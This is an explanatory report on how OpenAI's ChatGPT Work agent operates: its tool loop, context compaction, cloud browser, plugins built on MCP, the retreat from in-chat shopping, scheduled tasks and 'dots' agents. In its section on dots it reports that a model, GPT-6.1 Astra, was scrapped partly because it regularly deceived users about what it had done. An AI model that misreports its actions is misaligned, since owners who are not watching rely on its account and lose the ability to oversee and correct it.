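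Before launching Work, OpenAI published engineering posts that explain in detail how Codex works, but it has not done the same for Work. Both run on the same harness, so the posts are a good guide to Work's basic cycle. They don't cover the instructions OpenAI wrote for Work, its full set of tools, or when it shortens a long conversation. Outsiders have filled some of these gaps. A few weeks after launch, Shlok used Codex to help him probe the cloud version of Work from the inside. At the end of August, Willison (2026) published what he had worked out, calling Work "extraordinarily confusing and very powerful".

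### What the model receives

A language model takes in text or images and produces text. It cannot open a spreadsheet or send an email by itself. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains that when a model "uses a tool", it only proposes an action, and other software carries it out.

The harness therefore begins by assembling a prompt, the full text that the model will read. Bolin (2026) gives the order for Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. OpenAI's system message comes first, followed by descriptions of the available tools and model-specific instructions. The harness then adds the rules on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, and the name of its working folder. The user's request comes last.

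Each tool description gives a name, a purpose and the details the model has to supply. For the tool that runs commands on a computer, these include the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. Within the prompt, OpenAI's system message has the highest priority, followed by the developer's instructions and then the user's, so a user's request should not override OpenAI's rules.

Shlok found that ChatGPT Work starts each new task with a compressed summary of the user's recent tasks and files, along with the profile that ChatGPT keeps of the user. Full transcripts of old conversations are not on the agent's computer, so the agent has to search for them with a separate tool.

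Work probably does not put the analyst's whole spreadsheet into the prompt. Xu and colleagues advise developers against pasting in large tables, because this is expensive and makes the relevant parts harder for the model to find. They suggest keeping the data in a file or a small database, telling the model what the columns mean, and letting it fetch the rows it needs. Their advice is for OpenAI's developer service, but Work seems to handle files similarly, judging by its visible behavior.

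Ambiguous wording in the request can cause an error. "October" might mean the calendar month or the company's accounting period, which may close a few days later. If the spreadsheet has a column for each, the model may use the wrong one unless the analyst names the column. On its help page for Work, OpenAI advises users to state the result they want, any constraints, and the criteria for reviewing it.

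### From one action to the next

After reading the prompt, the model either writes a message to the user or requests a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message without requesting another tool. For the budget, it might go like this:

1. The model requests a command that lists the spreadsheet's sheets and columns. The harness runs it and returns the names.
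2. The model writes a short script that subtracts budget from actual spending. The harness runs the script and returns the differences.
3. Marketing is 20% over, so the model searches the analyst's email through a plugin for messages from the head of marketing.
4. The plugin returns a message from 6 October about paying a $12,000 trade-show deposit a month early.
5. The model writes another script that builds the slides, and the harness runs it and saves the file.
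6. The model tells the analyst that the slides are ready.

An arithmetic mistake could occur at step 2. If the script adds up the whole column, including the row marked "Total", it reports a budget of $920,000, spending of $942,000 and an overspend of $22,000, all double the correct figures. The percentage is still right, because $22,000 is the same share of $920,000 as $11,000 is of $460,000. An analyst who checks only the percentages would miss the mistake, but she would catch it by comparing total spending with the company's ledger.

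Step 4 could produce a different kind of mistake. Perhaps the head of marketing wrote again on 29 October to say that the deposit was only $9,000. If the search returns only the first message, the slides will attribute $12,000 of Marketing's $16,000 overspend to the deposit and leave $4,000 unexplained, when the unexplained amount is really $7,000. The slides would look equally convincing either way, so she could ask Work for the date and sender of every email it relied on, then open the ones behind the largest amounts.

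The model can start an action before earlier ones finish. In OpenAI's developer service, it can generate several commands at once, and the service runs them in parallel. One command could read the spreadsheet while another searches a folder of invoices.

A command that prints every transaction in October could add thousands of lines to the prompt, so the model sets a maximum length for each result. If a result is longer, the service keeps the beginning and end and marks where it removed text. This works well for a progress log but badly for a list of payments, because the payment that explains an overspend could easily be in the part removed. The model should therefore calculate from the file, not the printed list, and the analyst can ask how many rows the calculation included.

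### Keeping a long task within limits

OpenAI says that Work breaks a complex project into smaller steps and can work on it for hours. Codex has a tool for this, which the model uses to write a plan and update it as it goes. Shlok also found that Work inherits Codex's ability to use sub-agents, additional agents that take on parts of a task.

Every new request to the model includes everything that happened before it, so the model has more to process at each step. If each of 50 steps adds 1,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), the history grows to 50,000 tokens, but processing all of it again at every step would mean handling a total of 1,275,000. OpenAI avoids most of this repetition by caching, which reuses earlier computation as long as the beginning of the prompt stays exactly the same.

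Small changes can stop the cache from working. Bolin describes a bug in which Codex listed certain tools in an inconsistent order, so the prompts no longer matched and the model had to process them again. Switching models mid-conversation has the same effect. When a user changes a permission or moves to a different folder, Codex adds a new message at the end and leaves the earlier text unchanged.

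Caching reduces computation, but cached tokens still count toward the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one request, including its own response. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models available in Work, has a default window of 500,000 tokens, or several hundred thousand English words. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can still fill it.

When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter version. In an early version of Codex, the user started compaction by typing a command, and the model wrote an ordinary summary. Compaction now happens automatically and stores part of the history in encrypted form. Xu and colleagues write that this lets Codex sustain long coding tasks "without degrading quality", but they give no measurements.

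Because the compacted form is encrypted, the user can no longer read what the model kept. Suppose the analyst says early in a two-hour task that the slides should leave out a one-off legal payment. If compaction drops her instruction, she will find out only when the payment appears in the deck. She can reduce the risk by putting such rules in a file for the agent to reread before it builds the slides.

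### When the agent stops or asks

A turn, the work done in response to a user's message, ends when the model replies without requesting another tool. The reply may contain a finished file or a question. In Bolin's account, the model decides when the work is complete, and the basic loop has no separate step to check the result.

The user can give the model a way to check its work. If the analyst writes that total spending must match the ledger's $471,000, the model can compare its result with that figure and correct its script before it replies. A general instruction such as "Make sure the numbers are right" is much harder to test.

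The agent may also stop partway to ask for approval. *Unlocking the Codex harness* (Chen, 2026) explains that in Codex, the harness sends an approval request to the app and pauses the turn until the user allows or denies the action. The agent might make the slides without stopping, but it should ask before emailing them to every department head.

Cloud tasks can keep running after the user closes the browser tab because, as Chen explains of Codex on the web, OpenAI's servers store each task's state. A new session can then retrieve what happened.

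If the analyst replies that the deposit was $9,000, a new turn begins with the earlier conversation and working folder still available, so the agent can edit the existing slides. But the spreadsheet in that folder may be outdated. When a user uploads a file, Work keeps one copy in the task and another in ChatGPT's Library, which stores the user's files, and Shlok found that the two copies do not synchronize. If a different task corrects the Library copy on Wednesday, the original task will still use Tuesday's figures. The analyst should upload the corrected spreadsheet again before asking for changes.

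### Scripts, browsers and the screen

Code is usually the best way to handle the budget itself. A script can process 40,000 rows nearly as easily as four, and the analyst can rerun it or ask a colleague to read it. In the cloud, Work has its own computer, where it can install software, write scripts and keep databases. OpenAI may move a task to a different machine, but it saves the agent's files and restores them there. Shlok measured 8 processor cores, 20 gigabytes of memory and a 64-gigabyte disk for Pro subscribers, and 14 gigabytes of memory for Plus. That is more than enough for a departmental budget.

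Work can use a browser when information is only available through a website. If October's spending is in an online accounting service without a plugin, Work can open the service, choose the month and download a report. The desktop app has a built-in browser. For cloud tasks, Work controls a version of Chrome that runs on a separate machine. It can read pages, click, type, scroll, take screenshots, and move files between the browser and its own computer.

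On the web and desktop, a user can take control of this cloud browser, for instance to enter a password, and then return control to the agent. Work also keeps a replayable timeline of what the browser displayed. If the agent downloaded September's report by mistake, the analyst could find when it chose the wrong month.

On 25 August, OpenAI let Plus and Pro subscribers use the cloud browser on some websites that require a login. It said the model never sees the username or password, and a session may stay signed in for later tasks. John Voorhees of MacStories tried the feature that week and thought it "fantastic" for collecting and analysing data once he was logged in, but found getting past the login screen "still too frustrating" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

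A browser in a data centre also runs into sites that block automated visitors. Amazon's US site refused Shlok's session, and Google Photos repeatedly timed out when he asked Work to copy an album. Both tasks worked when he ran them on his own computer, which is worth trying when a site blocks the cloud browser. Work may attempt a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, if the user permits it, but its instructions forbid it to keep retrying or disguise itself.

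Since 31 August, supported websites have been able to offer tools directly to the desktop app's built-in browser. For example, an accounting site could provide a function that returns spending for a given month, so the agent would not have to find the right menu and button. Such a function is less likely to break when the site changes its layout, but site owners have to build it first.

If the accounting program runs only on the analyst's office PC, the agent can operate it by reading the screen, clicking and typing, a feature called computer use. This requires the desktop app and a local task. With computer use, nobody has to build a connection for each program, as Franzen (2026) explains in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. That matters for the many older office programs that will probably never get one.

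Each click depends on the agent reading the screen correctly, so an unexpected pop-up or a menu set to the wrong month can make the rest of the task go wrong. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Brockman said the model could fill out forms and move through spreadsheets "often at superhuman speed". Fortune (2026) called the interaction in OpenAI's accompanying video seamless, "albeit staged". For the budget, the analyst would do better to export one file from the accounting program and have a script do the rest. She should check the dates in the exported file before using it.

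### Slides, documents and Sites

Work can produce slides, documents and spreadsheets, which users open in interactive viewers inside ChatGPT. OpenAI said GPT-5.6, the model at launch, could follow a user's templates and reference files. But in its July notes for a related product, the ChatGPT sidebar in PowerPoint, OpenAI warned that advanced edits and matching a template "may still require review".

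Since 16 October, eligible Pro, Business and Enterprise users have also been able to work on presentations together in ChatGPT. They can edit the text and charts themselves or ask ChatGPT to do it, and they can export the deck to PowerPoint, PDF or Google Slides. The feature is part of Space, a shared area for files and documents that OpenAI introduced in September, along with Pages, which are documents several people can edit.

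Editable charts let the analyst check figures as well as change the design. She can click on Marketing's bar to see whether the value behind it is $96,000, while a picture of the chart would show only the bar's height. She should also compare the text with the chart, since the agent might correct a figure in one but not the other.

A Site is a small website or web app that Work builds and OpenAI hosts. The analyst could ask for a dashboard where each department head selects a month and sees spending against the budget. She would get a private preview, ask for any changes, and then publish the Site at its own web address. OpenAI opened a public beta in July for most paid plans, but not Go. The beta at first excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In October, OpenAI removed the fixed limit on how many Sites Plus and Pro subscribers could create.

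For Thursday's meeting, slides are probably the better choice. ChatGPT can update a Site when the information behind it changes, and since late September owners have been able to schedule recurring work on their Sites. This suits a dashboard that people consult all year. But if a department corrects an invoice on Thursday morning, a live Site might no longer match the figures the analyst prepared to explain. A faulty filter on a Site could also show the wrong department even when the data is correct.

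### The models behind Work

OpenAI added models to Work five times between early September and mid-November. The dates below are when each release began, and some users got access later.

| Date in 2026 | Model added to Work |
|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, at first for a limited set of organizations |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol, starting with Pro |
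| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

At the start of December, the latest models in Work were GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, from November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI charges developers four times as much per token for Astra as for Sol.

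Several older models remain available, depending on the user's plan. Users can keep the Default setting and move a slider to set how much the model reasons before acting, or select a specific model. More reasoning can use up a subscription's allowance faster. Sol would probably be enough for the budget, since the arithmetic is easy and the hard part is finding the right emails.

OpenAI changes the model behind Work often, so older impressions of it are unreliable. OpenAI has released several better models since July, so someone who gave up on Work then hasn't seen what it can do now. A company that approved a monthly report in September should test it again when the model changes, because even a better model may lay out a slide or interpret an instruction differently.

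### Test results

GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. The company estimated by simulation that GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 75. The original OSWorld, which academic researchers released in 2024, set tasks in real desktop programs and used scripts to check the resulting files and settings, so an agent could not pass just by claiming success.

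Astra was faster and more reliable, but it still failed more than a quarter of the tasks. Even a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long task. If a task took 50 actions and any one mistake ruined it, a 72.6% success rate would mean that each action went right about 99.4% of the time. This is only a rough guide, since real agents can notice and undo some of their mistakes. But it shows why an agent can look nearly flawless in a short demonstration and still fail at longer jobs.

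OpenAI also updated the Codex harness to make computer use faster. On Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, Astra with the new harness completed tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol had in the existing product. This comparison covers both the model and the harness. Because Work shares the harness, improvements to it can make Work faster even when the model stays the same.

For professional work more broadly, Rojas reports OpenAI's results on Agents' Last Exam, which tests tasks with many steps. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. The lower cost may matter more to subscribers than the higher score. If each task uses less of the allowance, the analyst may have enough left for Work to check the slides against the spreadsheet a second time.

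Some of the legal tests on which OpenAI reports results were designed by other organizations. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) reports first place on Harvey LAB-AA, an evaluation covering 24 areas of law, and a leading result on the Legal Research Bench from the testing company Vals AI. Both results are for a special legal configuration that Enterprise customers must request. They are good evidence of what OpenAI's technology can do in a specialised profession, but ordinary Work subscribers do not get the same system.

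OpenAI did not report a result for one of its own benchmarks of economic work when it launched GPT-6 Astra, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. The omission stands out because OpenAI defines AGI by the ability to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at the launch.

### Accounts from OpenAI and its customers

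OpenAI's finance team says Work and Codex cut month-end closing and forecasting from days to hours. Work helped the team find source data, move it into a spreadsheet, reconcile it, make slides and verify the results. These steps are close to the analyst's task and make the time saving plausible. But OpenAI sells the product, and it did not say how many mistakes the team found or how much time people spent checking.

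The sales team said Work turned notes from an initial customer conversation into a tailored demonstration within 24 hours, a process that OpenAI says normally takes weeks. A solutions architect and the technical team also worked on the demonstration, so some of the time saved may have come from getting the request to the right people sooner rather than from the agent's own work.

Angela Ferrante, head of enterprise marketing at the software company Zapier, used Work in early testing to review thousands of sales leads each month. Work traced contacts with potential customers through email and other records, found where staff had failed to follow up, and produced a weekly dashboard. She said it revealed "seven figures in potential sales". OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many of those potential customers Zapier won.

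## How outside services connect to ChatGPT

Canva, an online design service, can turn an outline into slides without the user leaving ChatGPT. The two companies' systems communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, and OpenAI built its partner apps on it in 2025. MCP lets Canva describe its functions once for every AI application that supports the standard, instead of building separate connections for ChatGPT, Claude and others.

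In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building MCP connections, a fourfold increase that year. Downloads overstate the number of developers because automated systems often fetch the same software repeatedly, but growth on that scale suggests that companies are using MCP.

### One request, from outline to slides

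A company that wants to connect its service to ChatGPT runs an MCP server, a program that receives requests from AI applications. ChatGPT retrieves a list of the server's tools, with a description of each. Canva's list might include one tool that makes a presentation and another that exports it as a PDF. The model uses the descriptions to choose between them, so it may not use a good tool if the description is badly worded.

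Suppose a geography teacher has drafted an outline about volcanoes in Chat and asks Canva to turn it into ten slides. If she has never used Canva in ChatGPT, she has to connect it first. She installs the plugin, signs in to her Canva account and reviews the permissions, following the steps in OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT also shows her Canva's privacy policy and the types of data Canva may receive.

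The sign-in uses OAuth, a method many websites use. Canva checks her password and gives ChatGPT a token, a digital pass limited to the permissions she approved, so ChatGPT never needs the password. She can disconnect Canva at any time, and OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) says this ends the app's access immediately. Canva may still keep the data it has already received.

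Once the teacher has connected her Canva account, the model selects the presentation tool and fills in the title and text. Depending on her settings, ChatGPT may ask for her approval before it sends the request. Canva's server checks the token, creates the slides in her account and returns a result, which can include text for the model and an interactive preview for the teacher. PPC Land explains that the preview is a small web page from Canva's server, which ChatGPT displays in a sandboxed frame to keep it separate from the rest of the app.

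If the teacher then wants a simpler fourth slide, ChatGPT sends Canva another request. Under earlier versions of MCP, the two systems opened a session, exchanged lists of supported features and kept the session open. The version of 28 July 2026 dropped sessions, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, so any of Canva's machines can answer any request. The standard's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), adds that an application can reuse a tool list for as long as the server permits. The teacher wouldn't notice these changes, but they make a busy service cheaper and easier to run.

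Booking.com, which the Financial Times named alongside Canva in June, partly fits the same pattern. ChatGPT can send it a city, dates and a budget, and receive a list of hotels. But Booking.com benefits from a hotel search only if it leads to a payment, and OpenAI and its partners have had much more trouble with payments than with searches.

### From partner apps to a single directory

Both companies were among the seven launch partners in October 2025, with Coursera, Expedia, Figma, Spotify and Zillow. OpenAI offered developers an audience of more than 800 million ChatGPT users (*Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK*, 2025), although the apps were not available at first in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. In December, OpenAI let any developer submit an app for review and opened a directory where users could search for apps.

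OpenAI gave Codex its own plugin directory in March 2026 and ran it alongside the app directory until 9 July, when it replaced the app directory with a plugin directory for Chat, Work and Codex. A plugin can combine a connection to a service with "skills", which are reusable instructions for a type of task. For example, a company could package its Canva connection with its rules for slide design. In September, OpenAI said it would also retire custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions, and let their creators move them to plugins.

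A single directory does not by itself bring partners more customers. The first apps had delivered little traffic, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Improve Developer Experience Around Third-Party ChatGPT Apps*, a summary of Bloomberg's March report. In August, OpenAI changed the rankings on the web and phones to favour plugins that people keep using after installing them. This should lower the ranking of apps that people try once and abandon. It may also hurt Booking.com, since even a satisfied customer books hotels only a few times a year, while an email plugin can be useful every day.

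OpenAI also offered eligible business workspaces a $50 credit for installing one of six plugins, including Canva, QuickBooks and Dropbox, and completing a qualifying task within a week.

### Panels, sign-in and shared allowances

At its developer conference on 29 September, OpenAI let plugins take up more of the ChatGPT window, with interactive panels, sidebar views, and viewers or editors for particular file types. If Canva builds such a panel, the geography teacher could keep a design open beside the conversation and select the part she wants ChatGPT to change. Plugins can also use forms. Choosing check-in and check-out dates on a calendar is easier and less open to misunderstanding than typing them into a chat.

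In *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) described these extensions as full apps inside ChatGPT. He saw the conference as an attempt to make ChatGPT an "operating system for work" on which other companies could build businesses.

Two other additions let people use their ChatGPT accounts outside ChatGPT. The first, Sign in with ChatGPT, works like the Google and Apple buttons on many login pages. Someone can open a Notion account, for example, without creating another password. OpenAI began introducing it on 29 July with Airtable, GitLab, HubSpot, Notion, Supabase and Vercel, which all make software for businesses or developers.

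Notion receives the person's name, email address and profile picture, if there is one, but no conversations or memories. A partner that wants more has to ask separately, as HubSpot does when it requests access to a customer's ChatGPT advertising account. OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT* lists the data OpenAI may collect in turn, including the name of the outside application, the permissions granted, the IP address and details of the device. A person who signs in this way everywhere therefore gives OpenAI a fairly good list of the other software they use.

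The second addition lets Plus and Pro subscribers use their ChatGPT allowance in other companies' apps. Normally, a developer who builds on OpenAI's models either pays for every request and has to recover the cost from customers, or asks them to set up their own paid developer accounts. Under the new arrangement, the subscriber approves the app and sets a limit for it, and the app draws on the subscriber's existing allowance. Shipper counted about 15 partners at the start.

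The code editor Zed offered something similar in May, before OpenAI's formal preview. Its makers thanked OpenAI for supporting subscriptions in outside tools "even as others move toward usage-based billing".

This spares small developers a large and unpredictable bill. It is also convenient for subscribers, but connecting an app doesn't increase their allowance, so a programmer who uses most of it in Zed on Monday has less left for ChatGPT Work on Tuesday. Sharing is off by default, and spending purchased credits requires a separate choice. The partner can still charge for its own product.

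These features make "super-app" a looser description of ChatGPT. WeChat keeps people inside one application, but people who sign in to an outside editor with a ChatGPT account and pay for its AI with their ChatGPT subscription may not open ChatGPT all day. OpenAI still handles the sign-in and supplies the model, which may suit the company just as well.

### Why OpenAI gave up its checkout

OpenAI had tried to handle purchases itself with Instant Checkout, which it launched in September 2025. The feature let people in the United States buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT, with Shopify stores to follow. Buyers confirmed the shipping details and paid in the chat, and subscribers could use the card they had on file. The seller handled delivery, returns and customer support. Order details passed through the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe.

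Shopify sellers paid OpenAI 4% of each sale on top of Shopify's usual fees, according to The Keyword, so a $50 vase would earn OpenAI $2. When several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT considered price, availability, quality and whether the merchant was the primary seller. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT also considered whether the merchant offered Instant Checkout, which raises doubts about OpenAI's assurances that its product rankings were impartial.

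Few merchants joined Instant Checkout, and those that did sold little. Shopify's president told investors in early March 2026 that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools of any kind, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Etsy reported low sales. A person familiar with the project told The Information that OpenAI's staff had realised people used ChatGPT to research products but not to buy them.

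The most specific figure came from Walmart, whose shoppers were only a third as likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT as when they clicked through to its website, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). The comparison may exaggerate the checkout's weakness, because people who click through to a shop have already shown some interest in buying. Walmart also had reasons to prefer its own website. Still, a threefold gap is large, and Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive responsible for its AI products, gave a believable explanation. He said customers feared that buying items one at a time would bring five boxes to the door, and wanted to add everything to the Walmart cart they had already started.

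An executive at another large retailer had given a longer list of missing features in October 2025, including live stock levels, coupons, loyalty points and collection from a shop. Instant Checkout "never got there," according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026). OpenAI's retail partners had spent decades developing most of these features for their own websites, and OpenAI was trying to rebuild them in a chat window.

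### Shopping without the checkout

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI said the first version of Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough and that merchants would use their own checkouts. It shifted its focus to helping shoppers choose products. They can browse pictures, upload a photo to find similar items, and compare prices, reviews and features side by side. OpenAI kept the Agentic Commerce Protocol but changed its role to carrying product lists and promotions from retailers to ChatGPT. Target, Sephora, Best Buy and The Home Depot were among the first to supply them, according to OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), and Shopify supplied its merchants' products automatically.

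In August, OpenAI added a restaurant search to ChatGPT that could show available tables from OpenTable, Resy and Yelp and let users select a time to book. OpenAI made the search available in Chat but not in Work, which is odd for a feature that ends in a booking. In October, it let shoppers save products for later and upload a selfie to see how clothes might look on them.

Walmart replaced Instant Checkout with an app containing Sparky, its own shopping assistant. According to The Paypers, the customer signs in to Walmart, the cart in ChatGPT matches the one on Walmart's site, and Walmart takes the payment. This addresses the five-box problem Danker described. Other companies divide the work between ChatGPT and their own systems differently.

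| Company | What the customer can do in ChatGPT | Where the customer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Shop with Sparky and a linked account | Walmart's own payment system |
| Shopify stores | Find and compare products | The store's website, sometimes in a browser inside ChatGPT |
| Instacart | Plan a grocery order | Instacart's website |
| Lowe's | Check product details and availability | Lowe's website |

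### How close this comes to a super-app

In every row, the outside company handles the payment and keeps the customer's account. ChatGPT brings in the shopper but does not complete the sale, so it works more like a conversational search engine than like WeChat, which also handles the payment.

Partners join mainly because they want to be where customers are looking. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put its combined audience at 1.2 billion people a week. Etsy valued the visitors ChatGPT sent to its site, even though few of them had bought anything in the chat. Expedia reported that traffic from AI search was growing fast and that a high share of those visitors went on to book. Chandhu Nair of Lowe's told Modern Retail that he did not expect an immediate lift in sales but wanted the company to be present if customers changed how they search.

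Marshal Cohen, a retail adviser at the research firm Circana, said they hold back because a shop that sells one item through someone else's app loses the chance to show the customer anything else and risks becoming an interchangeable supplier. Expedia argued that travellers prefer to book with a company that will help if something goes wrong. Instacart objects that a grocery order may contain dozens of items, some of them out of stock, and that its own site is better at offering substitutes. Only a very small share of its orders began with AI agents.

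Some app makers also told Bloomberg that approval was slow and that they received little data on how people used their apps, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI acknowledged that developers' experience needed to improve. A retailer that can see little of what customers do in ChatGPT has good reason to bring them back to its own site as soon as possible.

These objections matter less to companies that sell software by subscription. Canva earns the same monthly fee whether a customer edits slides on its website or in ChatGPT, and the added convenience may make the customer more likely to keep paying. But ChatGPT's own slide editor could become good enough to replace Canva. For now, ChatGPT is closer to a super-app for office work than for shopping or travel.

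Apple's rules impose another limit on iPhones. The App Store has rules for small apps that run inside larger ones, and AppleInsider wrote that Apple consistently uses them against super-apps. Apple also restricts what an iPhone app can do in the background or in other apps. Running Work in the cloud avoids some of these restrictions.

OpenAI has little power to stop its partners from working with competitors. Walmart planned to put Sparky into Google's Gemini a month after adding it to ChatGPT and was discussing a version for Claude. Because MCP is an open standard, a company that has built a connection for ChatGPT has already done much of the work needed to offer it elsewhere.

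## Agents that keep working between conversations

An ordinary Chat or Work task begins when the user sends a message. ChatGPT can also start work at a set time or when something changes in another app, and a dot can keep pursuing a goal that its owner set days earlier. Someone who sets up a scheduled task knows when it will run and roughly what it will do, while a dot's owner leaves more of the timing and the work to the agent.

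### Scheduled tasks

A scheduled task is an instruction that ChatGPT saves and carries out later, once or repeatedly. AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Tasks* (2026) dates the feature's current form to 17 June, when OpenAI added a page for managing tasks and began retiring Pulse, an earlier feature that prepared daily updates. In July, OpenAI made scheduled tasks part of Work, where they can use connected apps, a browser and, on the desktop, the user's own programs.

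OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* advises people to run a task once in a normal chat, correct the result, and then say in the same chat when to repeat it. The trial run helps keep a mistake from recurring every time the task runs. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT reads the day's calendar and related emails and writes a brief for each meeting, every weekday at 9:00. The sample instructions also tell it not to send messages or change any events.

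A task that needs only connected services can run in the cloud. For tasks that need files on the user's computer, the computer must be on and the desktop app running. Results appear in a Scheduled tab with a history of earlier runs, and ChatGPT can send a notification to the user's phone or email.

Most recurring tasks apply the same instructions to new information. A monitoring task also uses its earlier findings, so it can report only what has changed, and it can stop when a set condition is met. If a user asks to hear when a package arrives, ChatGPT may check Gmail every hour, or 168 times a week. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* warns that a completed task in Chat can use some of the allowance even when it has nothing to report.

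Users can also stop tasks by accident. Deleting or archiving the chat where a task began pauses the task, so someone who tidies up their chat history might pause a weekly report. Tasks can also start without a request. Connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's Finances feature may create a "Weekly finances update" that the user has to pause or delete.

### Automations that respond to events

On 25 August, OpenAI added tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives, someone posts in a Slack channel, or a GitHub pull request (a proposed edit to a project's code) changes. These tasks rely on webhooks, automatic notices that one service sends another. Webhooks let ChatGPT respond soon after an event, rather than up to almost an hour later, as can happen with an hourly task.

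To create an event-triggered task, the user describes the event and the desired response in Work, then reviews the trigger, any conditions and the instructions. A Gmail task can look for a particular sender or subject. For Slack, the user has to add @ChatGPT to every channel it should watch. Users set these tasks up on the web or a phone, where Work runs in the cloud, so their computers can be off. The desktop app shows existing tasks of this type but cannot edit their conditions.

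Each run uses the new message, the saved instructions and any information available from the connected apps. As with other tasks, the user reviews the results on the Scheduled page, where actions that need approval also wait. A user's event-triggered tasks can run up to 30 times an hour in total, and ChatGPT may group several events into one run. Instructions for monitoring a busy inbox therefore need to make sense when one run covers several messages.

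OpenAI expanded the feature on 29 September by letting plugins supply their own triggers through MCP, the standard that connects ChatGPT to outside services. In late November, its help page still listed only Gmail, Slack and GitHub as supported sources for event-triggered tasks. A company that collects complaints in another program would have to check whether that program's plugin supports events.

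### Dots

OpenAI introduced agents called dots the same day, at its developer conference. The owner gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and decides what it may do without asking. Each dot has its own cloud computer, so it can keep working after the owner closes the laptop. It then brings back results for the owner to review. At launch, dots ran on GPT-6 Astra.

ClawBeat's *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (2026), an AI-written summary of the newsletter Ben's Bites, describes a dot as a never-ending chat that hands jobs to separate Work or Codex chats and reports on their progress. The user can message or call it and choose its name and avatar. Shipper, who tested dots before the launch, also describes them as agents that retain context over time. A dot therefore takes over some of what the user does in Work, such as deciding that a job needs doing and checking on it later.

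On 28 October, OpenAI began a beta that lets Pro subscribers in the United States text their dots through iMessage or RCS, the successor to SMS. A dot can also text first when it has an update. It uses the same memory and plugins as in the app, so the owner can ask by text about something they discussed there. OpenAI says the dot can text only its owner and has no access to other conversations, though the messages pass through an outside company, Linq.

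The second addition, on 13 November, was ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot pay for a sweater or a hotel room after the owner approves the purchase. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, explains that Wallet gives the shop a substitute for the real card number. The dot uses the merchant's checkout, since OpenAI had given up its own less than eight months earlier. OpenAI warns that some websites may not accept purchases by agents.

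### Early tests and access

Casey Newton of Platformer named his dot Kicker. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), which summarizes his test, Kicker turned down a radio appearance that clashed with Newton's schedule and drafted an email to a lawyer about a new vacation policy. It also helped complete a form for an insurance broker by finding the office lease, researching city websites and checking budget documents.

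In limited testing, Newton found dots highly capable and intuitive, and more impressive than the rival agents he mentioned. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) wrote that he was using his dot "more and more" in the days after the conference. Both accounts come from the first week, when a new assistant is most interesting, so neither could show how well a dot manages a goal over several months.

Bonifacic (2026), in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, introduced the news with the line "Sure, seems safe." He had some reason for the sarcasm. The day before the launch, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done. Executives stressed that dots would use the older GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned. Honest reporting matters especially for an agent like this because its owner usually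 isn't watching and relies on the agent's account of what it did.

Access varies more by plan for dots than for scheduled tasks.

| Plan | Active scheduled tasks | Event-triggered tasks | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | 3 | No | No |
| Plus | 5 | Yes | In testing since November |
| Pro | 15 | Yes | Yes, in supported markets |
| Business | 10 | Yes | Business Premium only |
| Edu | 10 | If an administrator allows them | Not at launch |
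| Enterprise | 15 | If an administrator allows them | Beta, off by default |

Free users can run a recurring task at most once a day, within a window such as "morning", while eligible paid plans allow hourly runs and exact times. Users must be at least 18 to use Dots and must create them on a computer. At launch, OpenAI did not offer Dots to Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Wallet and texting were at first available only to Pro subscribers in the United States.

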